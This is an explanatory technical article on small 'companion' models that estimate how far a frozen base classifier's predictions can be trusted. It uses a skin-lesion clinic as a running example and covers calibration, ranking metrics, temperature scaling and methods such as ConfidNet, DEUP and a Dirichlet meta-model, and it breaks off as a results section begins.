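# Companion models for estimating the uncertainty of a larger model's predictions

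## What a companion model is and how its scores are judged

A companion model is a small model that estimates how far people can trust the predictions of a larger, already trained model, called the base model. The companion gives each prediction a confidence score, which should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. It does not change the base model, and it takes little compute to train and run by comparison.

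A clinic might buy an image classifier that assigns each photograph of a skin lesion one of seven diagnoses. The clinic can't retrain the classifier because it lacks both the vendor's training images and the money to train a network of that size. Its doctors still have to decide, for each photograph, whether to act on the diagnosis or check it themselves. Deferral means passing a case to a person or a stronger model instead of acting on the base model's prediction, and it helps only if some score picks out the right cases.

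*Post-hoc Uncertainty Learning using a Dirichlet Meta-Model* (Shen, Bu and colleagues, 2022) gives more ordinary reasons for the same problem. Companies with a product to sell usually put accuracy ahead of uncertainty estimates. Meeting privacy or fairness requirements may also have made a model's uncertainty estimates worse. And when a good pretrained model already exists, training another from scratch may waste resources. The paper divides the base model into a feature extractor Φ, which turns an input x into a set of internal numbers, and a final part h, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. The companion g takes Φ(x) as input, and a fixed formula computes the score from g's output. Training changes only the parameters of g.

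The phrase "companion model" comes from a 2023 MIT News article about that work, *Efficient technique improves machine-learning models' reliability*. Shen and colleagues write "meta-model", and other papers use "auxiliary model", "sidekick" or "surrogate". The idea is broader and older than their method. They cite earlier work in which a second model learns to predict whether the first one is right, and other work in which it predicts the first model's accuracy on unlabelled data. Prasanna Sattigeri, who helped develop the method, told MIT News that access to the base model's internals is better, but that a companion model can work from the final output alone.

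### Why the base model's own probability falls short

The clinic already has a confidence score of sorts. The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, the logit z_k, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The largest of these probabilities is a shaky measure of confidence, partly because the exponential magnifies small differences. A lead of three logits over another class means odds of about 20 to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their classifier misclassified about 5% of the test images and gave those wrong answers an average probability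 of 80%.

Training itself seems to inflate a classifier's probabilities. A classifier normally learns by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label, averaged over the training set. Once the network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still lower this loss by raising the probability of the correct label, for example from 0.95 to 0.99. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident. They offered this mechanism as the explanation but did not claim to have proved it. In one of their runs, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood on test images got worse, because the network's probabilities had become badly inflated. Overfitting of this kind is probably not the full explanation, since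 Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point to theoretical results on logistic regression in which calibration does not simply worsen as parameters are added.

These findings concern networks from about 2017, and later results differ. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured 180 image models and found the newest among the best calibrated. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found that three later designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) are underconfident on ImageNet, the usual benchmark of web photographs, meaning that they are right more often than their probabilities imply. Corrupting the images raised confidence relative to accuracy in every architecture, and the ImageNet pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images. Mattei and Loureiro report that language models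 are fairly well calibrated after pretraining, but that reinforcement learning and chain-of-thought reasoning then make their calibration worse. The clinic therefore has to measure whether its classifier's probabilities are too high or too low, because it cannot tell from the classifier's age or type.

### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons, which call for different remedies. The first is that the input may not contain enough information to determine the answer. If an early melanoma and a harmless mole look the same in a photograph, the correct label varies among images that are otherwise alike, and collecting more such photographs will not change that. This is called data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) gives class overlap and noisy labels as its typical sources, and notes that changing the problem can still reduce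 it, for instance by measuring something the photograph leaves out.

Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from training on too few relevant examples. A classifier trained almost entirely on photographs of pale skin will be unreliable on dark skin, even when the diagnosis is obvious to a specialist. More photographs of dark skin should help. By JUCAL's test, someone who knew the exact probability of each label for an input would have no model uncertainty about that input, even if every label were equally likely.

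A single list of class probabilities cannot separate the two. Suppose that two models fit the training data equally well and that each gives a new photograph a 50% chance of melanoma. Their average is 50%. Now suppose instead that one is certain of melanoma and the other is certain of a mole. The average is again 50%, but only here would further data settle a dispute. The usual formula makes the difference explicit with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

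entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + a remainder due to disagreement

The left side is total uncertainty, the first term on the right is data uncertainty, and the remainder is model uncertainty. Total uncertainty is log 2, about 0.69, in both cases, but it is all data uncertainty when both models answer 50% and all model uncertainty when they contradict each other. A base model that returns one list of probabilities leaves no remainder, so Shen and colleagues built a companion that outputs a distribution over such lists.

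The concepts behind the formula are less clear-cut than the formula itself. *Position* (2025), a critical review of the two-way split, considers such a pair of contradictory, fully certain models. Their model uncertainty is at its maximum if it is defined by disagreement, but close to zero if it is defined by how many models remain plausible, since only two are left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the terms in the formula are only estimates of the uncertainty that more data would or would not remove, and that they can be far off when the training set is finite.

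*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a proof based on a hidden two-valued fact that ordinary data never reveal. The disagreement term stays at log 2 however many ordinary examples are added, but one observation of a different kind removes it, much as a single biopsy can settle a diagnosis that no number of photographs will. The distinction is therefore useful for asking whether more examples like a doubtful case would help, but an "epistemic" label on a score is poor evidence that more of the same data would lower it.

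Two standard methods estimate the disagreement directly by producing several predictions for one input. One is an ensemble, a set of separately trained copies of the model. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train five networks by default, each on the full data from a different random start, and average their probabilities. This takes five times as much training as a single network, and five times as much computation for every answer.

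Monte Carlo dropout gets varied predictions from a single network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) keep it on at prediction time, run the same input through the network many times and average the results. The spread between runs measures the uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, but each answer takes many passes. The clinic cannot build an ensemble without the training images, and it can use dropout only if the vendor trained the network with it and lets the clinic switch it on. A companion adds only one pass through a small network.

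### Ranking and calibration

Any confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways. One is ranking, meaning whether correct predictions get higher scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error or, equivalently, that the error has the higher uncertainty score. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC also measures how well a score detects out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data. The comparison is then between familiar and unfamiliar inputs instead of correct and wrong answers.

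Softmax probabilities do rather well on this measure. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an AUROC of 0.93 for the same probabilities that averaged 80% on wrong answers, because correct answers mostly got even higher ones. But this result is less useful to the clinic than it looks, because errors are rare and AUROC doesn't account for how rare. A doctor who reviews the lowest-scoring cases cares what share of them are real errors. The area under the precision-recall curve, a stricter measure, tracks that share. With errors as the target, it was 43% in the same experiment, compared with 5% by chance. The score is therefore informative, but a good part of what it flags is correct.

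Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy: of all predictions given 80%, 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on the failure. It sorts n predictions into bins B_1, …, B_M by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the cases:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

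For 1,000 photographs in three bins the sum might look like this.

| Cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | | | | ECE = 0.06 |

On average, the stated confidence differs from the actual accuracy by six percentage points. ECE uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident. This one is overconfident, but one that stated 0.85 for the first group and 0.60 for the second would also score 0.06. The score also depends on the bins, which vary between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of cases. Minderer and colleagues also warn that estimates of ECE can be strongly biased, so small differences between papers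 mean little.

A score can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and every correct answer is scored 0.99 and every error 0.95. AUROC is exactly 1 because every correct answer outranks every error, but all 100 predictions scored 0.95 are wrong. With bins 0.1 wide, all the cases fall into one bin, where mean confidence is 0.986 and accuracy is 0.90, so ECE is 0.086. With bins 0.01 wide, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE rises to 0.104. If all 1,000 answers are instead scored 0.90, calibration is perfect and ECE is zero, but the score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

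Whether the clinic needs accurate ranking or accurate probabilities depends on how it defers. A doctor with time for fifty photographs a day can review the fifty with the lowest scores, so only the ranking matters. If the clinic acts without review wherever the estimated chance of error is below 10%, the estimates have to match the actual error rates. That rule would let all hundred errors through in the example above, even though the scores are perfectly ranked.

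### Temperature scaling

Average over- or underconfidence has a cheap repair. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 at T = 1, and 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14 at T = 2. Dividing the logits by a positive number preserves their order, and so does the exponential, so the predicted class and the accuracy never change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property. They also show that the method works from probabilities alone, by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to one, so it can be used when a vendor provides probabilities but hides the logits.

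Finding T requires labelled cases from outside the training set. The standard method is to choose the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood on those cases, a one-dimensional problem that a computer solves in a fraction of a second. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with a hundred classes. A more flexible method that fits a whole matrix of numbers overfitted the calibration data and raised ECE to 0.255. Temperature scaling can also correct underconfidence, and Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016. The fit holds only for data like the calibration set. On the most heavily corrupted images, scaling with a temperature fitted on clean images left the EVA model's ECE 0.034 higher than no scaling.

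Temperature scaling also does not tend to improve the ranking. It leaves the order of cases by top probability unchanged when there are two classes, and although it can change the order when there are more, it has no tendency to rank errors lower. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 have a higher top value than 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14, but at T = 0.5 the top values become 0.71 and 0.85, which reverses the order. Two photographs with identical logits get identical scores at any temperature, even if the training set held thousands of images like one and none like the other. Distinguishing them requires information that is not in the final probabilities.

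## Choosing the kind of companion and the source of its training signal

The missing information can come from the base model's inner layers or from the photograph itself. What a companion can use depends on how the clinic runs its classifier. If the network runs on the clinic's own computers, a companion can read every layer. If the clinic sends photographs to a vendor's service, it gets back only a diagnosis and perhaps seven probabilities. The companion also needs a training signal, which is some evidence of when the base model goes wrong. This evidence is often harder to get than access to the model.

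### What the companion can read

The base model's internal features give a companion the most information. They already describe the photograph's colours, edges and shapes, so the companion may need only a few small layers on top of them. But a companion that uses these features works with only one base model. When the vendor ships a new version, the features change and the clinic has to train the companion again.

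A companion that reads only the final outputs has less information, but it can do more than temperature scaling. It might learn that the classifier is often wrong when it splits its probability between melanoma and mole, and rarely wrong when it splits it between two harmless conditions. It still can't distinguish between photographs that produce identical outputs.

Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) measured how much access to a model's internal layers helps a companion in *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*. Their "whitebox" companion used probes, which are simple linear classifiers that each predict the class from a single layer's output. They attached 17 probes to an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and left the classifier unchanged. A second-stage model used the probes' outputs to estimate the probability that the classifier was right.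 In the "blackbox" version, the second stage received only the classifier's ten final probabilities.

On clean data, access to the classifier's inner layers made no difference. With a second stage built from decision trees, the blackbox and whitebox companions both had an AUROC of 0.91, and so did the plain softmax probability. When Chen and colleagues replaced 30% of the training labels with wrong ones, softmax fell to 0.74, while the blackbox companion reached 0.80 and the whitebox companion 0.88. The order stayed the same when they added images from classes the classifier had never seen. Inner layers therefore seem to help most when wrong labels have made the final probabilities less reliable, and a clinic whose classifier was trained on clean labels may see no gain.

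A companion can also be a separate network that reads the photograph directly. It doesn't need access to the base model's internals and may pick up details that the base model's features have lost. But it has to learn its own features, so it is larger and takes more training than a few added layers. Asymmetric Duos, for example, pair a large classifier with a smaller one and combine their outputs.

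When a model is available only through an interface, the user can't access its inner layers or use Monte Carlo dropout or any score that needs the weights. The user can still use a separate network, even if the service returns only a label. An output-only companion works if the service returns probabilities, which only some language-model services do. The user can also send a language model the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary, which takes one query per answer. This doesn't help with an ordinary image classifier, because it gives the same answer every time.

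### What "no extra labelled data" means

The claim that a companion needs no extra labelled data has different meanings in different papers. For Shen and colleagues, it means that the companion, which outputs a Dirichlet distribution, learns from the base model's original training set. ConfidNet, the companion in Corbière, Thome and colleagues' *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), also reuses the training labels. This suits the company that built the model and still has the images on file, but not the clinic, for which the vendor's training set would be extra data.

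Labels from other tasks can sometimes replace labels from the target task. Thermometer, a companion that predicts a suitable temperature for a language model, is trained on tasks with known answers and then used on a task without them. For images, early results with this kind of transfer were poor. *URL* (Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2023) trained eleven kinds of uncertainty score on ImageNet and tested them on birds, cars and products from unfamiliar classes. Each score had to predict whether the image with the most similar internal features belonged to the same class. The best two, one of them a small head trained to predict the network's loss, averaged an AUROC of about 0.57. A network trained on labels from the new datasets reached 0.68. In a further test, ordinary training on about two labelled images per class, or 200 images for the birds, was enough to match the best transferred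 scores.

A companion can also be trained on a target that requires no labels, such as the base model's own variability. Semantic entropy probes do this for language models. The method samples several answers to each question, measures how much they differ in meaning, and trains a small probe to predict that amount from the model's internal features. The probe can then estimate the variability in one pass, without repeated sampling. However, variability does not reveal errors that the model makes consistently. If a language model gives the same false answer ten times, the variability is zero, and even a perfect probe would rate the answer as safe.

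The last option does use new labels. The clinic can collect a held-out set of labelled cases that the base model did not train on, and record where the model fails. Chen and colleagues trained their companion this way. In *DEUP*, Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021) train a companion to predict the size of the base model's error. With a fixed dataset, this also requires cases that the base model has not fitted.

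| Method | What the companion reads | What it learns from | New labels for the task? | Possible through an interface? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackbox companion | Final probabilities | Right and wrong answers on held-out cases | Yes | If the service returns probabilities |
| Linear probes | All inner layers | Right and wrong answers on held-out cases | Yes | No |
| ConfidNet | A late inner layer | Original training labels | No, given the training set | No |
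| Dirichlet companion | Several inner layers | Original training labels | No, given the training set | No |
| DEUP | The input, plus optional extra features | Size of the error on unseen cases | Yes | Yes |
| Asymmetric Duos | The input, through a second network | Labels for the same task | Some, to weight the two models | If the service returns probabilities |
| Thermometer | Inner features of a language model | Labels from other tasks | No | No |
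| Semantic entropy probes | Inner features of a language model | Variation among sampled answers | No | No |

Every method in the table that avoids new labels reads the base model's inner layers. A team that can only query a language model through an interface could still train a separate network to predict how much the model's answers vary, but it would first have to sample all the answers needed for training.

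### Learning when the base model is wrong

The most direct approach is to train the companion to predict whether the base model got a given case right. Machine translation researchers were doing this by 2004, and Chen and colleagues applied the idea to the layers of a deep network.

A good model makes few mistakes on its own training set, so a companion trained on that set has few errors to learn from. A model that is 99.9% accurate on 50,000 training images makes only 50 errors. A companion that labels every prediction correct would then be 99.9% accurate but detect no errors. The 50 errors are probably also unusual cases, such as mislabelled images, because the model got them wrong even after training on them. They may have little in common with the mistakes it makes on new photographs.

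Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images into 30,000 for the classifier, 10,000 for the companion and 10,000 for tuning. If the classifier did as well on the companion's images as on the test set, where it was 90.4% accurate, it made about 960 errors on them. The split lowered the classifier's accuracy, since the same design reaches 92.5% when it trains on all 50,000 images. The clinic's classifier is already trained, so setting cases aside would not make it less accurate, but at 95% accuracy doctors would have to label 1,000 photographs to find 50 errors.

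ConfidNet eases the shortage by changing the target. Instead of "right" or "wrong", the companion learns to predict the true-class probability, which is the probability that the base model gave to the correct class:

c*(x, y) = p_y

where y is the correct label of input x. Training images come with labels, so the target is known for each of them. For a new photograph the companion has to estimate it. The companion consists of five small layers on top of the classifier's second-to-last layer, and training minimises the squared difference between its output and the target.

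Suppose the correct diagnosis is "mole". For one photograph, the classifier gives mole 0.48 and melanoma 0.50, and for another it gives mole 0.02. A yes-or-no target has the same value for both errors. It also has the same value for a narrow success at 0.52 as for a clear one at 0.99. The true-class probability, here the probability given to mole, differs in all four cases, so even correct answers show how close the classifier came to a mistake.

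The new target also stays closely tied to correctness. If the true-class probability is above 1/2, the answer must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer must be wrong, because some other class must be above 1/K. With seven diagnoses, only values between about 0.14 and 0.5 are ambiguous.

On CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 45.4% with softmax, 48.0% with a companion trained on the yes-or-no target and 49.9% with ConfidNet, which is trained on the finer target of true-class probability. The finer target accounts for a little under half of the gain over softmax, and having a trained companion at all accounts for the rest. A follow-up, *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2020), averaged five runs and found a somewhat larger gain,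 from 48.4% to 53.7%. AUROC rose much less, from 0.912 to 0.921. The finer target is less informative when the model has nearly memorised its training set, since almost every true-class probability is then close to 1.

Held-out labels aren't always better, however. Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet once on the training images and once on a held-out tenth of the data. With a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the held-out version scored 33% on the same measure, against 57% for the version trained on the training images. The held-out version was one point worse on CIFAR-10 and very slightly better on CIFAR-100.

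Their explanation is based on the number of errors in each set. The digit classifier was more than 97% accurate on both sets, so the much smaller held-out set contained far fewer errors. On CIFAR-100 the classifier was 96% accurate on training images and 66% accurate on held-out ones, or roughly 2,000 errors among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images. When a team holds out a tenth of its data, the held-out error rate has to be about nine times the training error rate for both sets to contain the same number of errors. A model that is 99.9% accurate on its training set reaches that point once it gets about 1% of new cases wrong, which is why held-out labels are usually the better training signal for such models.

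DEUP predicts the size of the error and then tries to remove the part that no amount of data could fix. Let R(x) be the base model's expected loss on input x, and let A(x) be the expected loss of the best possible predictor, which is the data uncertainty. The difference is the excess risk, which Lahlou and colleagues take as their measure of model uncertainty:

excess(x) = R(x) − A(x)

For example, suppose that 70% of photographs that look exactly like this one show a melanoma and 30% show a mole, while the classifier gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its expected log loss is −0.7 log 0.9 − 0.3 log 0.1, or about 0.76. A predictor that gave the true proportions would still have an expected loss of 0.61. The excess is 0.15, so most of the loss comes from the photograph's ambiguity. The subtraction is sensitive to errors in the estimate of the data uncertainty, A(x), and a 10% error would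 change the excess by about 40%. If no estimate of A(x) is available, the predicted loss is an upper bound on model uncertainty.

The argument for DEUP is that it can account for errors that disagreement among ensemble members misses. If all the members are too simple for the problem in the same way, they can agree on a wrong answer, so their disagreement is close to zero even though the excess risk is large.

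Lahlou and colleagues designed DEUP mainly for settings in which labelled cases keep arriving, such as choosing which experiment to run next. DEUP needs no separate held-out set in these settings, because it measures the base model's error on each new case before adding that case to the training data. Once the base model has trained on a case, its error there usually shrinks, so the error the companion learned from is out of date. To correct for this, DEUP also gives the companion features that reflect the current training set, such as an estimate of the density of training data near the input.

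### What each option costs

Kirchhof and colleagues timed their methods on ResNet-50, a standard image network. They call the timings rough because other work on the shared storage may have slowed some runs. Nine extra dropout passes added 9.4 milliseconds, so one pass takes about a millisecond, and most of the remaining time is probably spent loading images and storing results. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on this.

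| Method | Training beyond the base model | Parameters (millions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | None | 25.6 | 3.7 |
| Small head that predicts the loss | The head | 29.8 | 3.7 |
| Ten output layers on one shared network | The extra output layers | 46.0 | 3.7 |
| Dropout, ten passes | None, if the network trained with dropout | 25.6 | 13.1 |
| Second network a tenth of the size (estimate) | One full run of the small network | 28 | 3.8 |
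| Five separate networks (estimate) | Four more full runs | 128 | 8 |

The small head adds 16% to the parameters and no measurable time. Kirchhof and colleagues trained it together with the network, so their training times are a poor guide to those of a companion on a frozen base model. Such a companion should take less compute to train, because the base model can process each training image once and the companion can reuse the stored features.

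ConfidNet needs this little computation only in its basic form, which uses a small head. The full version also copies the classifier's feature extractor and fine-tunes the copy, which raised its score on CIFAR-100 from 72.7% to 73.7%. Every image must then pass through a second network nearly as large as the first. Many users would do better to keep the small head, since the full version gains only one point.

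Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, compared three ways to estimate the uncertainty of networks that replace slow simulations of the air flow around cars. An output head that returns a prediction and its variance together needed one training run and one evaluation per car. Dropout needed one training run and 20 evaluations per car, and an ensemble needed five training runs and five evaluations per car.

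Using more computation did not improve every score. On familiar car shapes, the correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.73 for the head, 0.56 for dropout and 0.55 for the ensemble. Part of the head's variance comes from a small network fitted to the remaining errors. Without that part, the head's correlation was 0.61, which suggests that learning directly from errors is worthwhile. But the ensemble was much better at recognising an unfamiliar body style, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the head and 0.65 for dropout. The head was trained jointly with its network, so these results are only indirect evidence about companions.

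Small samples are part of the problem for the sampling methods. An estimate of spread from S samples has a relative error of approximately 1/√(2(S − 1)), which is about 35% for five ensemble members and 16% for 20 dropout passes. On a second dataset, of flow around aircraft wings, going from 5 to 40 dropout passes raised the correlation with the actual error from 0.57 to 0.66, and most of the gain came by the tenth pass.

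### Scores that need no companion

A companion has to beat the scores available without one. The larger model already outputs a softmax probability, which matched Chen and colleagues' companions on clean data. Kirchhof and colleagues found that the entropy of the class probabilities distinguished unfamiliar datasets from ImageNet better than their loss-predicting head did.

Trust Score (2018) divides the distance from an input to the nearest training example outside the predicted class by the distance to the nearest example in that class. In Corbière and colleagues' tests, it outperformed softmax on the precision-recall measure for handwritten digits, at 52% against 38%, but did worse on CIFAR-10, at 38% against 45%. It also requires the training examples, and searching them is slow when there are many.

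Gradient norms need neither training examples nor a second model. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) is a recent proposal of this kind. The gradient ∇f lists how fast an output f of the base model changes as each weight changes. Training data never fix the weights exactly, so suppose that the true values deviate from the learned ones by small random amounts with covariance matrix Σ. To a first approximation, the variance of the output is then

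Var f ≈ ∇fᵀ Σ ∇f

For a network with a billion weights, Σ has a billion times a billion entries. If we assume the weights are equally uncertain in every direction (isotropy), a single number σ² can replace the matrix, and the variance becomes σ²‖∇f‖². Since σ² is the same for every input, the length of the gradient is enough to rank inputs by variance.

Such a score requires a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so the score roughly triples the computation per answer, whereas a small head adds almost none.

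Isotropy is also a strong assumption. Suppose the data fix one weight closely, with variance 0.01, and leave another loose, with variance 1. An input with gradient (3, 0) then has an output variance of 0.09, and one with gradient (0, 1) has a variance of 1. The squared gradient norm, which assumes isotropy, is 9 for the first and 1 for the second, so it ranks them in the wrong order. A companion can avoid this mistake by learning from actual errors, but only if it has enough of them. With few labels, the gradient norm may be the better choice for anyone with access to the weights. Users who can reach the model only through an interface can't compute the gradient norm, so their companion has to beat whatever probabilities the service returns and, for a language model, the variation among repeated answers.

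## Training a companion on a frozen classifier's internal features

Shen and colleagues train their Dirichlet companion on the base model's training images, so in the clinic's case the vendor would have to train it. The companion outputs a distribution over class probabilities, from which the user can calculate different scores for different purposes.

### From internal features to a distribution

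The companion takes as input the outputs of several of the frozen classifier's intermediate layers. For CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues used the image network VGG-16 and took its features after each pooling layer, which shrinks the internal representation of the image. Early layers respond to simple patterns and later ones to more complex features. An unfamiliar image is unlikely to resemble the training images at every level, so using features from several levels should make it easier to detect.

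A small block of fully connected layers processes the features from each of these points. Each layer halves the number of values, and the block ends with one number per class. A final layer takes the outputs of all the blocks and again returns one number per class. With seven diagnoses and four blocks, for example, it turns 28 numbers into seven. The exponential of each output g_k is a positive number:

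α_k = exp(g_k)

These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities π_1, …, π_K. Its average list is

E[π_k] = α_k / α_0, where α_0 = Σ_k α_k

The sum α_0 is the total concentration. The larger it is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its average.

The average is the softmax of the companion's outputs. Adding the same constant to every output leaves the softmax unchanged but rescales α_0. The companion uses this common level, which has no effect on an ordinary classifier's predictions, to represent model uncertainty. The companion also predicts a class of its own, which may differ from the base model's.

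### The training objective

For an image with correct label y, the companion learns to maximise

ψ(α_y) − ψ(α_0) − λ · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

averaged over the training images. Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and for large numbers it is close to the natural logarithm. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

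The difference ψ(α_y) − ψ(α_0) is the expected value of log π_y, the log-probability of the correct label, when the probabilities are drawn from the companion's Dirichlet distribution. Under this distribution, π_y on its own follows a beta distribution with parameters a = α_y and b = α_0 − α_y. The expected logarithm of a beta variable is the derivative of log[Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b)] with respect to a, which is ψ(a) − ψ(a + b).

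This difference rises when the correct class gets a larger share of the total concentration, and also when the total grows while the shares stay the same. If the correct class has a share of 0.9, the difference is −0.126 for a total of 3 and −0.106 for a total of 100, and it approaches log 0.9, or −0.105, as the total grows. Training would therefore keep raising the total unless something counteracted this.

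The divergence term balances the rest of the loss by penalizing the companion's distribution more the further it moves from Dir(1, …, 1), the flat distribution in which every list of class probabilities is equally likely. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shen and colleagues used 0.1 for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 0.001 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

For a single image, the distribution that best balances the two terms has a density proportional to π_y^(1/λ), so the correct class gets α_y = 1 + 1/λ and every other class gets 1. With λ = 0.001 and ten classes, the target concentration is 1,001 for the correct class and 1,010 in total. This total is the same for typical and odd images, because the objective does not measure how many similar images the training set held. Any difference in total concentration between familiar and unfamiliar images therefore has to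 come from how the trained network responds to new features. Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evidential Transformation Network* that theoretical work has criticised such objectives for similar reasons.

### Equal probabilities with different concentrations

Suppose the only diagnoses are melanoma, mole and wart. The companion outputs α = (90, 5, 5) for photograph A and α = (2.7, 0.15, 0.15) for photograph B. Both outputs give melanoma a probability of 0.90 and each of the others 0.05, but the total concentration is 100 for A and 3 for B.

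Across lists of probabilities drawn from the two distributions, the probability of melanoma has a standard deviation of 0.03 for A and 0.15 for B. Nearly every draw for A therefore gives a probability close to 0.90. For B, more than a third of the draws give a probability above 0.99, and about one in thirty gives one below 0.5.

The division of entropy into data and model uncertainty works as it does for an ensemble, with draws from the Dirichlet distribution in place of ensemble members. The average entropy of the draws has a closed form:

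expected entropy = ψ(α_0 + 1) − Σ_k (α_k / α_0) · ψ(α_k + 1)

Subtracting it from the entropy of the average prediction leaves the part due to disagreement between draws, known as mutual information.

| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters α | (90, 5, 5) | (2.7, 0.15, 0.15) |
| Total concentration | 100 | 3 |
| Top probability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of the average (total uncertainty) | 0.394 | 0.394 |
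| Expected entropy (data uncertainty) | 0.385 | 0.241 |
| Mutual information (model uncertainty) | 0.010 | 0.153 |

Top probability and entropy are the same for photographs A and B. Shen and colleagues use these two scores to find likely errors, a task for which the source of the uncertainty doesn't matter. To find out-of-distribution inputs, they use mutual information or total concentration. Mutual information is about 16 times as high for B as for A.

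These two scores often carry almost the same information. When every parameter is large, mutual information is approximately (K − 1) / (2(α_0 + 1)), which depends only on the total concentration α_0 and the number of classes K. For photograph A, the approximation gives 0.0099, and the exact value is 0.0097. In Shen and colleagues' main tests, the AUROCs of the two scores differ by at most 0.002.

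Their third score for model uncertainty, differential entropy, can mislead when Dirichlet parameters are below 1. It measures how widely the Dirichlet density spreads, so a higher value should mean more uncertainty. It is −4.95 for A and −9.89 for B, which wrongly ranks B as the less uncertain of the two. Parameters below 1 concentrate the density at the corners and edges of the space of probabilities, and differential entropy is low for such a density even when it is spread over opposite corners. The score did about as well as the other two in most of Shen and colleagues' tests, but total concentration and mutual information are safer choices.

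### When to stop training

A common rule is to stop training when the loss on held-out images begins to rise. Shen and colleagues found that this worked poorly for estimating uncertainty. They suggest that the companion may be at its most accurate at that point but still overconfident.

Their alternative sets aside a random fifth of the training images (10,000 for CIFAR-10). They make noisy copies of these images by shuffling pixels, blurring, and changing the contrast. Training stops when the companion's uncertainty score best separates the originals from the copies, as measured by AUROC, for example.

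The rule needs no new photographs, but it depends on a guess about what unfamiliar inputs look like. Blurred images with the wrong contrast are a reasonable stand-in for photographs from a faulty camera, but a much poorer one for a sharp photograph of a skin disease that the training set didn't include.

To detect errors, Shen and colleagues instead stop training when the score best separates correct from incorrect predictions on the held-out images. This rule requires labels for those images but no noisy copies. Because the two rules may stop training at different points, a clinic that wants to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs may need two versions of the companion.

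### How well it detects unfamiliar images

Shen and colleagues tested companions for three classifiers: a small network called LeNet on MNIST, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet on CIFAR-100. They averaged each result over five runs. Every test mixed 10,000 test images from the classifier's own dataset with 10,000 from another source, such as SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs.

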